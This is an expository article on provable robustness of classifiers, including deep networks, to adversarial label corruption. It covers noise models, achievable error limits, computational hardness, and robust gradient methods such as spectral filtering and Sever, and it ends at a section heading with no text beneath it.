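# Provable robustness to arbitrary label corruption in deep networks, and how far it reaches large models

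## Training a classifier when any of the labels may be wrong

In supervised classification, a learning algorithm receives inputs paired with labels, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", and produces a rule that assigns labels to new inputs. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, measures such a rule by its risk, which is its average 0–1 loss over new inputs. The loss is 1 when the rule's answer differs from the correct label and 0 when it agrees, so the risk is the share of new inputs that the rule gets wrong. Some training labels are wrong because they come from hurried annotators, automatic web scraping and occasionally people with an interest in the outcome. Researchers have asked what anyone can still prove about a deep network trained on such labels when nobody knows which ones are wrong or why.

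A deep network computes its answer through layers of simple units, and its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers, determine what those units do. The 0–1 loss is useless for adjusting the parameters because a tiny change in one usually leaves the loss unchanged. Training therefore minimises a smooth substitute, most often the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the example's given label. The gradient is the list of derivatives of this loss with respect to every parameter. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small random batch of examples, averages the gradients over the batch, moves the parameters a short step in the opposite direction, and repeats.

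Suppose a toy network has one parameter w and one input feature x, such as a score for how pointed the animal's ears are. It gives "cat" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). The derivative of the loss with respect to w is (p − y)·x, with y = 1 for the label "cat" and y = 0 for "dog". Suppose also that training has reached w = 1 and the next batch holds ten photographs of cats, each with x = 2, so that p = 0.88. With ten correct labels, the average gradient is −0.24, and a step size of 0.5 moves w to 1.12. If one label is changed to "dog", that example contributes +1.76 while the other nine still contribute −0.24 each. The average gradient is then −0.04 and w moves only to 1.02, so one wrong label in ten cancels more than four fifths of the step.

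In that calculation, the label appears only in the factor p − y, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output. Liu, Sun and colleagues observe in *Learning Deep Neural Networks under Agnostic Corrupted Supervision* (2021) that the same holds for networks of any size. A wrong label changes only this derivative, because the other factor in the gradient depends only on the input and the parameters.

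### The corruption game

Liu and colleagues state the problem, called agnostic label corruption, as a game. An adversary, who may know the learning algorithm and the whole clean training set of n examples, replaces up to a fraction ε of the labels with any valid labels and leaves the inputs unchanged. The learner then trains on the corrupted set without knowing which labels changed. The corruption rate ε is the only limit on the adversary.

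An adversary can do a great deal of damage by corrupting a small fraction of the labels. CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, two of which are cats and dogs. At ε = 0.1 the adversary can relabel every cat as a dog, which leaves no training image labeled "cat". Real annotators rarely make such systematic errors. Proofs assume an adversary because a guarantee that holds against the worst choice of εn labels also holds for annotators who get εn labels wrong, though it may be far too pessimistic about them.

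*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that an adversary who must commit to a policy before the sample is drawn is as strong as one who sees the sample first, up to polynomial factors in sample size. The result covers the game above, where the penalty is 0 for leaving an example alone, 1/ε for changing its label and infinity for changing its input, and the average penalty over the sample may not exceed 1. The construction runs the original algorithm on a random subsample, and the proof requires a full set on the order of n⁴ examples for a subsample of n. Ignoring constants, a million images would yield a usable subsample of about thirty. The theorem therefore leaves open whether hiding the data from the adversary helps at the sample sizes used in practice.

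### From chance to choice

Other models of label error give the adversary less freedom, or more. The table runs roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Model | What decides which examples are exposed | What happens to the label | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, one rate | A coin with the same odds for every example | It flips | Untouched |
| Random noise, class-dependent | A coin whose odds depend on the true class | It flips | Untouched |
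| Input-dependent (Massart) noise | A coin whose odds vary with the input but stay below 1/2 | It flips | Untouched |
| Malicious classification noise | A coin with the same odds for every example | The adversary changes it or leaves it | Untouched |
| Agnostic label corruption | The adversary, up to a fraction ε | The adversary changes it | Untouched |
| General corruption | The adversary, up to a fraction ε | The adversary changes it | The adversary may change them |

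The rows nest only roughly. Under class-dependent noise, more than half of one class's labels may be flipped, as long as the two classes' flip rates sum to less than 1. Massart noise does not allow this. Random noise with one rate is the special case of Massart noise in which every label has the same chance of being flipped, as *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (2021) notes. *Classification Under Misspecification* (2020) describes Massart noise as an adversary that controls a random fraction of the examples. For example, some crowdworkers may be prejudiced and mislabel at will, but only the items that the platform happens to send them.

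Random noise is mild because the better classifier still disagrees with fewer of the noisy labels. If every label flips with probability η, a classifier disagrees with a noisy label either because it is wrong and the label survived, or because it is right and the label flipped. Its rate of disagreement is therefore η + (1 − 2η) × risk. At η = 0.3, a classifier with 5% risk disagrees with 32% of the noisy labels and one with 20% risk disagrees with 38%. With enough data, a learner that minimises disagreements will find the better classifier. Diochnos shows that this also works under malicious classification noise, where an adversary chooses which of the labels exposed to it to flip, at least when the learner searches a finite class that contains the true classifier. Whenever the adversary leaves an exposed label unflipped, the true classifier gains an agreement, and a bad classifier gains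 at most one.

Choosing the positions changes everything. Diochnos has an example in which inputs are strings of bits and the correct label depends only on how many of the bits are 1. The learner takes, for each count of 1s, the label that most examples with that count carry. An adversary selects counts that together cover a tenth of all inputs and flips barely more than half of the labels at each. This costs slightly over 5% of the labels and forces an error of at least 10%. Random flips at 5%, or for that matter at 40%, would leave the right label in the majority at practically every count that matters, given a large enough sample. (The factor of two is no accident: no deterministic classifier can guarantee an error below 2ε in general, as Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, recounts.)

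In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the same contrast between a random subset and a chosen one for general corruption. If an efficient learner must cope with every possible distribution of inputs, the two adversaries are nearly equivalent, apart from some extra error. If the distribution is fixed in advance, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, an efficient learner can solve some problems at a given rate of randomly placed corruption, but no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy on them at a hundredth of that rate if the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. These problems are purpose-built classes of Boolean functions, and they bear on image classifiers only by analogy.

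The terminology in this literature is inconsistent. Learning theorists call agnostic label corruption "nasty classification noise". Diochnos classifies it as a poisoning attack rather than noise, arguing that under noise the adversary never chooses which examples to target.

### Two meanings of "agnostic"

The word "agnostic" has an older use, which Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, traces to a 1994 paper by Kearns and colleagues. In that use, the learner assumes nothing about the target. Examples come from an arbitrary distribution over inputs and labels, and the labels need not follow any rule. The learner tries to come within a small margin of OPT, the lowest error of any classifier in the class under study. In the corruption game, correct labels do exist, but the learner doesn't know how someone has changed them.

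Servedio points out that one can read the older setting as the newer one by treating the best classifier as the truth and the OPT fraction of labels it misses as corrupted by an adversary. But the two traditions often measure error differently. Blanc distinguishes error against the given labels from error against the original, uncorrupted ones. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong and a classifier disagrees with 10% of the labels it sees. The classifier may be perfect, or it may be wrong on 20% of inputs because it fitted all the false labels and missed an equal number of true ones. A theorem about the first kind of error can therefore look like a robustness result but guarantee much less.

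### Networks that can fit any labels

The learner in the bit-counting example cannot reproduce an isolated error, because it must give the same answer to every string with the same count. Deep networks lack this protection. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR10 with a random one and trained standard networks on them. An Inception network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test images, about chance level. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of random labels without any retuning. When only some of the CIFAR10 labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

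This made a family of guarantees uninformative for deep networks. A standard theorem bounds a classifier's risk by the sum of its training error, the Rademacher complexity of its model class (a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the class fits random labels), and a term that shrinks with more data. If the class fits random labels perfectly, its Rademacher complexity is close to 1, so the theorem gives an upper bound of about 1, which doesn't usefully limit an error rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that deep networks clearly can generalise, but that a theorem explaining why has to use more than the architecture, such as the size of the weights or the bias of the training algorithm.

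Networks can develop the capacity to fit random labels even when trained on correct ones. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a vision transformer on ImageNet's correct labels and attached one extra layer to predict a random label for each image, without letting this task influence the rest of the network. By the end of training, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels. It failed on top of an untrained network, so training on correct labels had itself produced features specific enough to tell individual images apart.

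Larger models can memorize more random labels. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that small transformers store about 0.78 bits of random-label data per parameter, and that capacity grows roughly linearly with parameter count. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter for language models in a different set-up. A random label among 1,000 classes carries about 10 bits. At the lower rate, if it held at that scale, a model with a billion parameters could store nearly 80 million such labels.

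It is less clear whether memorising wrong labels ruins a network. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit addition with 5% of the answers wrong. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct answer to almost all of the mislabelled sums. They learned the wrong answers only later, and still added new numbers correctly. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), also on arithmetic, reports the opposite order, in which networks memorise wrong labels faster than correct ones and generalise much later. The order matters because many practical defences treat whatever a network learns early as correct.

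Label errors also hurt pretrained language models. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), flipping 40% of sentiment labels lowered Qwen2-0.5B's accuracy from 94.4% to 57.7% and Llama-2-7B's from 94.1% to 85.1%, while typing errors in 40% of the reviews left both at about 94%. Individual results are noisy (Llama-2 scored slightly better with 30% of labels flipped than with none), but the gap between flipped labels and typing errors is large. None of these experiments placed the errors where they would lower accuracy most.

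### Three things called a guarantee

Papers on label corruption use the word "guarantee" for three different promises.

A **risk bound** guarantees that the trained classifier misclassifies at most a stated share of new, correctly labelled inputs. Most people would want this guarantee, but the random-label experiments show why it is hard to get for deep networks.

A **stationarity guarantee** is a proof that training will reach parameters where the gradient of the loss on the clean labels is small. Liu and colleagues prove one for SGD. If corruption shifts the gradient estimate by at most ζ at every step, SGD reaches a point where the squared norm of the clean gradient is on the order of ζ², and further steps do not improve on that. They describe the link between a small gradient and accuracy on new data as a hypothesis. The link can fail in extreme cases. For example, a network whose hidden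 units all output zero gives the same output for every input, and its gradient can be exactly zero.

A **certificate** is a guarantee that one particular prediction would stay the same after any r changes to the training data. Here r is a number of examples, whereas ε is a fraction. The largest r for which the guarantee can be proved is the certified radius. Wrong predictions can also be certified, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test examples that are both correctly classified and certified at a given r.

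A method may protect the average error, the course of training, or the answer on a single input. None of these guarantees implies another, and much of the disagreement between approaches starts there. Methods that estimate gradients robustly protect the course of training, but they must assume something about how strongly the outputs respond to the parameters. Analyses of extremely wide networks can follow training exactly, if one accepts the idealisation. Certificates can avoid assumptions about the network by training many models on separate pieces of the data, but this can lower accuracy, so the remaining accuracy has to be checked. Practical methods that filter or reweight suspicious labels mostly suit natural errors, so users have to judge whether their errors are natural. A further question is whether any of the proofs would still give a useful number for a model with billions of parameters.

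## The limits learning theory sets: achievable error and hard computation

Suppose a learner picks a classifier from a fixed class, and one member of the class, c, labels every clean example correctly. The most direct strategy, empirical risk minimisation, is to pick the classifier ĥ that disagrees with the fewest of the given labels. A short derivation bounds the risk of ĥ under agnostic label corruption.

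The adversary has changed at most εn of the n training labels. The true classifier c disagrees only with those labels, and ĥ minimises disagreements, so ĥ also disagrees with at most εn labels. When ĥ is wrong on a training input, either the adversary changed the label or the label is still correct and ĥ disagrees with it. Each case occurs at most εn times, so ĥ is wrong on at most 2εn training inputs. The adversary left the inputs alone, so they are still a fair sample of future inputs, and the risk of ĥ is at most 2ε plus a sampling term that shrinks as n grows. With ε = 0.1 and 50,000 images, the adversary changes 5,000 labels and ĥ disagrees with at most 5,000, so ĥ is wrong on at most 10,000 training images, or 20%. The argument holds for any number of classes.

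### Where the factor of two comes from

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, established the limit of 2ε for deterministic classifiers with an example that Blanc recounts. Two possible targets agree everywhere except on a single input x\*, which makes up a share 2ε of the data. Under either target, the adversary flips half of the labels at x\*, which corrupts a share ε of the data. The two labels then appear equally often at x\*, so the training set looks the same under both targets. A deterministic classifier gives only one answer at x\*, so its error is at least 2ε under one of the targets.

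With ε = 0.1, x\* makes up a fifth of the data. In a training set of 50,000 examples, x\* appears about 10,000 times, the adversary flips 5,000 of those labels, and the classifier risks being wrong on 20% of new inputs. Collecting more data adds more copies of x\* with the same even split of labels.

A classifier that tosses a coin at x\* is wrong there only half the time, so its error is ε, or 10%, under either target. Blanc proves that randomised classifiers can get arbitrarily close to ε for every class with a finite sampling term, and that ε is the limit for them. The idea is easiest to see with labels and answers written as +1 and −1. Let h(x) be the average answer of the randomised classifier at x, and y the given label. For any classifier c,

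share of inputs where h and c differ − share of labels that differ from c = ½ · average of c(x)(y − h(x)).

If the right-hand side is close to zero or negative for every c in the class, the same is true for the true target, whichever c that is. The second share is at most ε for the true target, so h is wrong on little more than ε of the inputs. Blanc's algorithm repeatedly finds the c that most violates this condition, gives it more weight in a pool, and predicts by majority vote among classifiers drawn at random from the pool. Each search is a disagreement-minimisation problem, which limits the speed of the method.

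The example with x\* needs an input that recurs thousands of times, which photographs rarely do. Blanc shows that when no single input has much probability, one can fix the coin tosses in advance and obtain a deterministic classifier with almost the same error. But an adversary can still force a learner that simply minimises disagreements into an error of almost twice the adversary's budget, as in the bit-counting example of the previous section, where every input is rare.

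### Malicious and nasty noise

Two older models let the adversary replace whole examples, including their inputs. In one of them, malicious noise, which Valiant introduced in 1985, the adversary gets a chance to replace each example independently with probability ε. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that a learner cannot guarantee an error below τ when the noise rate is τ/(1 + τ) or more. Equivalently, at noise rate ε no deterministic classifier can guarantee an error below ε/(1 − ε), which is 11.1% at ε = 0.1.

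Diochnos gives a short version of the proof. Two targets differ only on an input v, which here has probability 1/9. The adversary controls 10% of the examples, so uncorrupted copies of v make up 0.9 × 1/9 = 10% of what the learner sees. The adversary uses its 10% to add copies of v with the wrong label. The learner then sees both labels at v equally often and has to guess. Kearns and Li's result holds for practically any class of interest, however much computing time or data the learner has.

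The nasty noise model of Bshouty and colleagues is the same as general corruption in the earlier table, except that the number of examples the adversary may replace is random, with an average of εn. The 2ε argument applies almost unchanged, because ĥ can be wrong on an original example only if the adversary replaced that example or ĥ disagrees with its given label. The example with x\* also applies, since a nasty adversary can choose to change only labels.

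The table gives the lowest error any learner can guarantee in general, leaving out sampling terms, with the value at ε = 0.1 in brackets. Blanc's 2026 paper completed the right-hand column.

| What the adversary may do | Deterministic classifier | Randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Change labels of its choice | 2ε (20%) | ε (10%) |
| Replace randomly selected examples (malicious) | ε/(1 − ε) (11.1%) | half of ε/(1 − ε) (5.6%) |
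| Replace examples of its choice (nasty), input distribution unknown | 2ε (20%) | 3ε/2 (15%) |
| Replace examples of its choice (nasty), input distribution known | 2ε (20%) | ε (10%) |

For deterministic classifiers, an adversary gains more from choosing which examples to corrupt than from rewriting the inputs. One that chooses which labels to change, but can change nothing else, forces 20% error, while one that can rewrite everything in a random tenth of the data forces 11.1%. The last two rows differ because a learner given the distribution of clean inputs, or just a trustworthy unlabelled sample, can detect when an adversary has shifted the inputs.

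Blanc and colleagues calculated how much error increases for efficient learners when the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt instead of corrupting randomly selected ones. If an efficient algorithm reaches error τ under malicious noise (random positions) for every input distribution, they convert it into one that reaches roughly τ(1 − ε) + ε under nasty noise (chosen positions). With τ = 1/9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives exactly 20%, the deterministic limit. Blanc has since shown that nobody can reduce this increase, even with randomised classifiers.

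The unlimited gap for a fixed input distribution comes from a construction with a secret key. The labels in one part of the input space encode the key, and the labels in the rest look random to anyone without it. A malicious adversary can only add examples that contradict the honest ones, so the learner can at least tell which bits of the key are in doubt. A nasty adversary can change bits undetectably, and because the code words are mostly zeros, it can erase the key by turning the few ones into zeros.

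The gap shrinks to a factor of two in the noise rate for a natural family of algorithms. These algorithms ignore both copies of an input that appears once with each label. A malicious adversary can therefore imitate one nasty replacement with two corruptions, one to cancel an honest example and one to insert a false one. Blanc and colleagues leave open whether paying attention to contradictory examples helps an algorithm on any natural learning problem.

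A common way to make learning reliable is to train several models on separate parts of the data and keep the one that does best on a held-out part. Blanc and colleagues also give a counterexample in which this fails under nasty noise, because the adversary sees all the parts and can coordinate its changes across them. They construct a more careful procedure that works.

### The sampling term for a deep network

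The sampling term depends on how many classifiers the learner could have picked. If the class contains N classifiers, the term is at most √(ln(N/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. This follows from applying Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sample average is far from its mean, to each classifier in turn.

A network with P parameters, each stored in 32 bits, can represent at most 2^(32P) classifiers, so ln N is at most about 22P. For the Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR10, the sampling term is about 18.8. At ε = 0.1, the theorem therefore gives an upper bound on the risk of 0.2 + 18.8, which is uninformative because risk cannot exceed 1.

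Reducing the term to 0.05 would require about 7 billion labelled images for this small network, and about 2 trillion labelled examples for a network with a billion 16-bit parameters. With 50,000 images, the term is 0.05 for a model with eleven parameters.

Counting bits is crude, and learning theorists usually prefer the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible labelling. For a halfspace, a classifier that splits the inputs with a flat boundary, the VC dimension is only d + 1, where d is the number of input features. One proof in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) uses the fact that a sample proportional to (d + 1)/t² brings the term down to t. With 20 features and t = 0.05, that is 8,400 examples times a constant. The VC dimension doesn't help with the Inception network, because the network's ability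 to fit random labels makes VC bounds as uninformative as those based on Rademacher complexity.

The first half of the 2ε argument works better for such a network than for a simple class. A network that fits every given label is wrong on exactly the fraction ε of training inputs whose labels the adversary changed. But the second half, which extends the result from training inputs to new ones, fails.

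### Minimising disagreements is hard

The results so far allow the learner unlimited search time. In practice the search is often computationally infeasible, even for very simple classes. Diochnos presents a result by Angluin and Laird for conjunctions, which are rules of the form "answer yes if features 1, 4 and 7 are all present". Finding the conjunction with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard, because a fast method would also solve the vertex cover problem, which asks for k points of a graph that together touch every edge.

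In the translation, each point becomes a "yes" example in which one feature is missing. Each edge becomes a "no" example in which two features are missing, repeated so often that any rule with few disagreements must classify it correctly. A conjunction with at most k disagreements exists exactly when k points suffice to touch every edge. No fast algorithm can therefore minimise disagreements exactly unless P = NP. Conjunctions may still be learnable in other ways, and for random noise Diochnos describes an efficient method that uses each feature's statistics instead.

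The hardness results are stronger for halfspaces. A halfspace classifies an input by whether a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold, so it amounts to a network with a single unit. If all labels are correct, linear programming finds a good halfspace quickly, but a few wrong labels can make the problem intractable. In 2006, Feldman and colleagues, and separately Guruswami and Raghavendra, showed assuming only P ≠ NP that no efficient algorithm can always find a halfspace that agrees with 51% of the labels when some halfspace agrees with 99%.

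Their results cover only algorithms that must output a halfspace, so they leave open whether an efficient algorithm could do better by outputting a richer classifier, such as a neural network. Daniely ruled this out in 2016 for inputs that are strings of bits. His result applies to every efficient algorithm, whatever kind of classifier it outputs, but it needs a stronger assumption, a variant of Feige's hypothesis. Roughly, the assumption is that no efficient algorithm can recognise certain random logical formulas as unsatisfiable.

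*Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) reaches the same conclusion from an assumption that cryptographers have studied for much longer. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the assumption is that no efficient algorithm can approximate the length of the shortest vectors, or find a set of short independent ones, in every lattice. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error noticeably below 1/2, even when the best halfspace has an error that tends to zero as the number of features d grows. Any fixed corruption rate, whether 0.1 or 0.001, exceeds that vanishing error once d is large enough. Efficient learning remains possible at corruption rates up to the order of (log d)/d, or about 0.7% for a thousand features, ignoring constants.

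In the hard data sets, the inputs lie in thin parallel slabs along one secret direction, and the labels alternate from slab to slab. In every other direction the inputs look like Gaussian noise. Anyone who knows the direction can separate nearly all the slabs with a polynomial that changes sign between them, and a polynomial in a few features is a halfspace in the larger space of their products. An algorithm that could distinguish this data from Gaussian noise with uniformly random labels, without being given the direction, would solve the lattice problem.

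These theorems measure error against the given labels, but they also limit error against the correct ones, because the two errors differ by at most ε. An efficient learner that guaranteed 30% risk on clean labels at ε = 0.1 would disagree with at most about 40% of the given labels, which Tiegel rules out. Likewise, if an efficient method of training deep networks guaranteed 30% risk at ε = 0.1 whenever the correct labels come from a halfspace, whatever the inputs, it would solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. Any guarantee that training can achieve in reasonable time must therefore assume something about the data or promise something weaker than low risk.

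### Efficient algorithms when the inputs are well behaved

Real inputs presumably do not come in secret slabs. Theorists usually rule out such arrangements by assuming that the inputs are Gaussian, or at least log-concave, a family of single-peaked distributions that includes the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a ball. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) reports that, for log-concave inputs and halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, the best known polynomial-time algorithms reach an error of O(OPT), a constant times the error of the best halfspace. For Gaussian inputs, this extends to all halfspaces.

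In the corruption game, OPT is at most ε, so the error against the given labels is at most Cε for some constant C, and the risk on clean labels is at most (C + 1)ε. At ε = 0.1, this guarantee is better than a coin toss only if C is below 4, but at ε = 0.001, C can be much larger.

The O(ε) guarantee can also be uninformative when one class is rare, because a classifier can meet it without learning anything. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) points out that a constant classifier does this under random noise. If 5% of inputs are positive and 10% of labels are wrong, always answering "negative" gives a risk of 5%, half the corruption rate.

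Getting close to OPT itself, rather than a multiple of it, takes much more computation. A method based on polynomial regression reaches error OPT + τ on Gaussian inputs in time d^O(1/τ²), where d is the number of features. Ignoring constants, that is d^100 for τ = 0.1. Tiegel shows that under the lattice assumption the exponent must be nearly this large.

Huang and Juba prove a related limit for halfspaces through the origin, where the earlier constructions did not apply. They assume that it takes nearly exponential time to solve the Learning With Errors problem, which is to tell linear equations with small random errors apart from pure noise. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves OPT + 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c) for any c > 0. The slack above OPT shrinks very slowly and is still around a quarter with a million features, so the theorem does not exclude an efficient algorithm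 with a modest fixed slack.

Huang and Juba report another limit, due to Diakonikolas and colleagues, on the smooth losses that people train with. Even for Gaussian inputs, minimising a convex, non-decreasing substitute for the 0–1 loss, such as cross-entropy on a single unit, cannot guarantee an error below the order of OPT · √log(1/OPT). The extra factor is modest and grows slowly as OPT falls, from about 1.5 at an OPT of 0.1 to 2.6 at 0.001. Efficient algorithms with O(ε) error therefore have to do something other than ordinary logistic regression.

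Even under weaker noise, efficient algorithms need assumptions about the inputs to get close to OPT, the error of the best halfspace. Under Massart noise with flip rates of at most η, they reach an error of η + τ for any input distribution. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) cites hardness results showing that this is the best efficient algorithms can do. The paper studies data that also change over time, a case in which no earlier efficient method tolerated label noise. OPT can be far below η. If 1% of inputs have a flip rate of 0.1 and the rest have none, the best halfspace disagrees with 0.1% of the labels, but the guarantee is only for an error of about 10%.

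Two recent lines of work loosen the assumption of smooth, bell-shaped inputs. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) covers inputs that are strings of bits. Testable learning, the subject of *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*, lets the algorithm check the data first. The algorithm may reject a data set as badly behaved, but if it accepts, its classifier is guaranteed to have error close to OPT. This addresses how a user would know that the assumption behind all the positive results above holds.

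Similar results hold for a single neuron that outputs a number, such as a logistic unit. In 2022 Diakonikolas, Kontonis, Tzamos and Zarifis proved that gradient descent on log-concave inputs reaches a squared loss within a constant factor of the best neuron's. If outputs and labels lie between 0 and 1 and the true neuron fits the clean labels exactly, changing a fraction ε of the labels raises its loss to at most ε, so gradient descent reaches a loss of O(ε). Getting arbitrarily close to the best neuron's loss is again computationally hard. Tiegel mentions lower bounds for ReLU units, the standard building block of deep networks, that hold even when the inputs are Gaussian.

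All of these algorithms train a single unit, and their proofs rely on the simple geometry of one direction in input space. For networks with many layers, which lack that geometry, researchers have mostly made assumptions about the training process instead of the inputs. This approach gives risk bounds for very wide networks and stationarity guarantees for more ordinary ones.

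## Estimating the gradient robustly, and why the first method did not fit deep networks

Labels affect training only through the average gradient. If an algorithm could keep that average close to the one the clean labels would give, the network would train almost as if nobody had changed a label, without the algorithm having to identify the wrong labels. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) built a training method on this idea. The method relies on the fact that the gradient of the average loss is the mean of the individual examples' gradients, so methods for estimating a mean from corrupted data apply to it.

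### Descent with a biased gradient

Write φ for the loss on clean labels and ∇φ for its gradient. Suppose the algorithm steps along ∇φ + b instead of ∇φ, where b is the bias that corruption causes and its length is at most ζ. The proof assumes that φ is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move. With a step size of 1/L, smoothness gives

new loss ≤ old loss − (‖∇φ‖² − ‖b‖²)/(2L).

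The clean loss therefore falls whenever the clean gradient is longer than the bias. Let F be the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The total fall over T steps cannot exceed F, so adding up the steps gives

average of ‖∇φ‖² over T steps ≤ 2LF/T + ζ².

If F = 2.3, roughly the loss of a network that assigns equal probability to ten classes, and L = 10 and ζ = 0.1, the bound is 0.02 after 4,600 steps and 0.011 after 46,000. It never drops below 0.01. Random mini-batches add noise, which smaller steps average out, and Liu and colleagues prove the theorem with this noise included.

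An adversary can make training stop at this floor, because wherever the clean gradient has norm at most ζ, the bias can cancel it exactly and leave the parameters unchanged. Prasad and colleagues saw an extreme case in linear regression, where at a high enough corruption rate their algorithm never left its starting point.

If the loss is strongly convex (it curves upward at some minimum rate in every direction), a small gradient implies that the parameters are close to the best ones. University of Washington's *Lecture 17* (2025) gives a short proof in which each step shrinks the distance to the best parameters by a constant factor and adds an error proportional to the bias, so the distance settles at the order of ζ. The losses of deep networks are not convex, so for them the theorem guarantees only a small gradient.

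### Estimating a mean when some points are false

An adversary who controls a single point can put the ordinary mean anywhere by moving that point far enough. The median is much safer in one dimension. If clean values follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and a tenth of all values are false and lie far to the right, the median moves by only 0.14.

Taking the median of each coordinate separately works badly in high dimensions. The same shift of 0.14 can occur in all d coordinates, which by Pythagoras gives a total error of 0.14√d. For a network with a million parameters that is 140, while clean gradients in this example have a standard deviation of 1 in any one direction.

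Discarding the points farthest from the centre doesn't work either. If the clean points have a standard deviation of 1 in each of a million coordinates, a typical one lies about 1,000 from the centre. An adversary can place false points at that distance, all in one direction. None is unusually far away, but if they make up a tenth of the data, they shift the mean by 100.

Corrupted points that shift the mean in a shared direction can be detected because they also increase the variance in that direction. If a fraction ε of the points shifts the mean by δ, those points must lie δ/ε from the clean mean on average along the direction of the shift. This adds at least δ²(1 − ε)/ε to the variance in that direction. Spectral filtering finds the direction in which the data vary most and removes points that lie far out along it, until no direction has much more variance than clean data would. If clean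 data have variance at most σ² in every direction, the remaining shift is on the order of σ√ε, whatever the dimension.

Suppose a model has two parameters and eight clean gradients: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their mean is (0, 0) and their variance is 0.75 in every direction. An adversary adds two false gradients at (4, 4).

- The mean moves to (0.8, 0.8), an error of 1.13.
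- The coordinate-wise median is (0.5, 0.5), an error of 0.71.
- The variance is now 5.72 along the diagonal through (1, 1) and 0.60 across it, so the filter examines the diagonal.

The filter scores each point by its squared distance from the mean along the diagonal. Each false point scores 20.48, and the highest-scoring clean point, (−1, −1) on the opposite side, scores 6.48. The filter then draws a random threshold between 0 and 20.48 and removes every point at or above it. This always removes both false points, and it removes (−1, −1) with probability 0.32. On average, the filter removes 0.8 clean points. If it removes only the false points, the mean returns to (0, 0), and if it also removes (−1, −1), the error is 0.2.

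### Sever

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) turned this filter into a training method that covers general corruption, including corrupted inputs. It works as follows.

1. Train a model on the current data until the average gradient is close to zero.
2. Compute every example's gradient at the trained parameters and subtract the average. This gives a matrix with one row per example and one column per parameter.
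3. Find the matrix's top singular vector, which is the direction in which the gradients vary most, and score each example by its squared projection onto it.
4. If the scores are no larger than clean data would explain, stop and return the model. Otherwise remove high-scoring examples with a random threshold and return to step 1.

Diakonikolas and colleagues filter only after training has converged, because a round of filtering takes more computation than a gradient step and few rounds removed anything when they filtered at every step.

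The proof shows that each round removes at least as many false examples as good ones on average. With probability at least 9/10, the method therefore discards no more than 11εn examples. When it stops, the average gradient of the remaining examples is within O(σ√ε) of the true gradient, which is the average over new, clean data. Training has already reduced the average gradient of the remaining examples to some small value, at most γ, so the true gradient is at most γ + O(σ√ε). The proof also needs at least two thirds of the data to remain, so with these constants it covers corruption rates up to about 3%.

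The theorem does not require a convex loss, so it formally includes neural networks. But it assumes there is a single set of at least (1 − ε)n good examples whose gradients, at every parameter setting, have variance at most σ² in every direction and an average within σ√ε of the true gradient.

A network that memorises its training set, including the wrong labels, violates the assumption about the average. Once it has fitted every label, almost every example's gradient is near zero, so all the scores are close to zero and the filter stops without removing anything. The good examples' average gradient is then also near zero, regardless of the gradient on new data.

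Diakonikolas and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in their experiments with linear models. They trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier, on 4,137 emails from the Enron corpus and added outliers designed to evade detection. With 1% outliers, Sever's error was at most 7.34%, compared with 3% without outliers and worst-case errors of 13.43% to 20.48% for the other defences. With 3% outliers, six of the 48 attacks raised Sever's error well above 7%, to as much as 13.53%. The model had classified some outliers correctly, so these had zero gradient and the filter could not detect them until it had removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% on all six attacks.

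They also predicted the activity of drug candidates by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. With 10% outliers, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, against 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on the original data. One alternative removed the examples with the largest loss. In a separate test on synthetic data, an attack tuned against this defence raised its error above 30% with only 1.5% outliers. The false examples had losses well within the normal range, so methods that keep examples with small losses may not remove them. In all these attacks the attacker could choose inputs as well as labels, so the results are weaker evidence about label corruption alone.

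### What the convex theory settled

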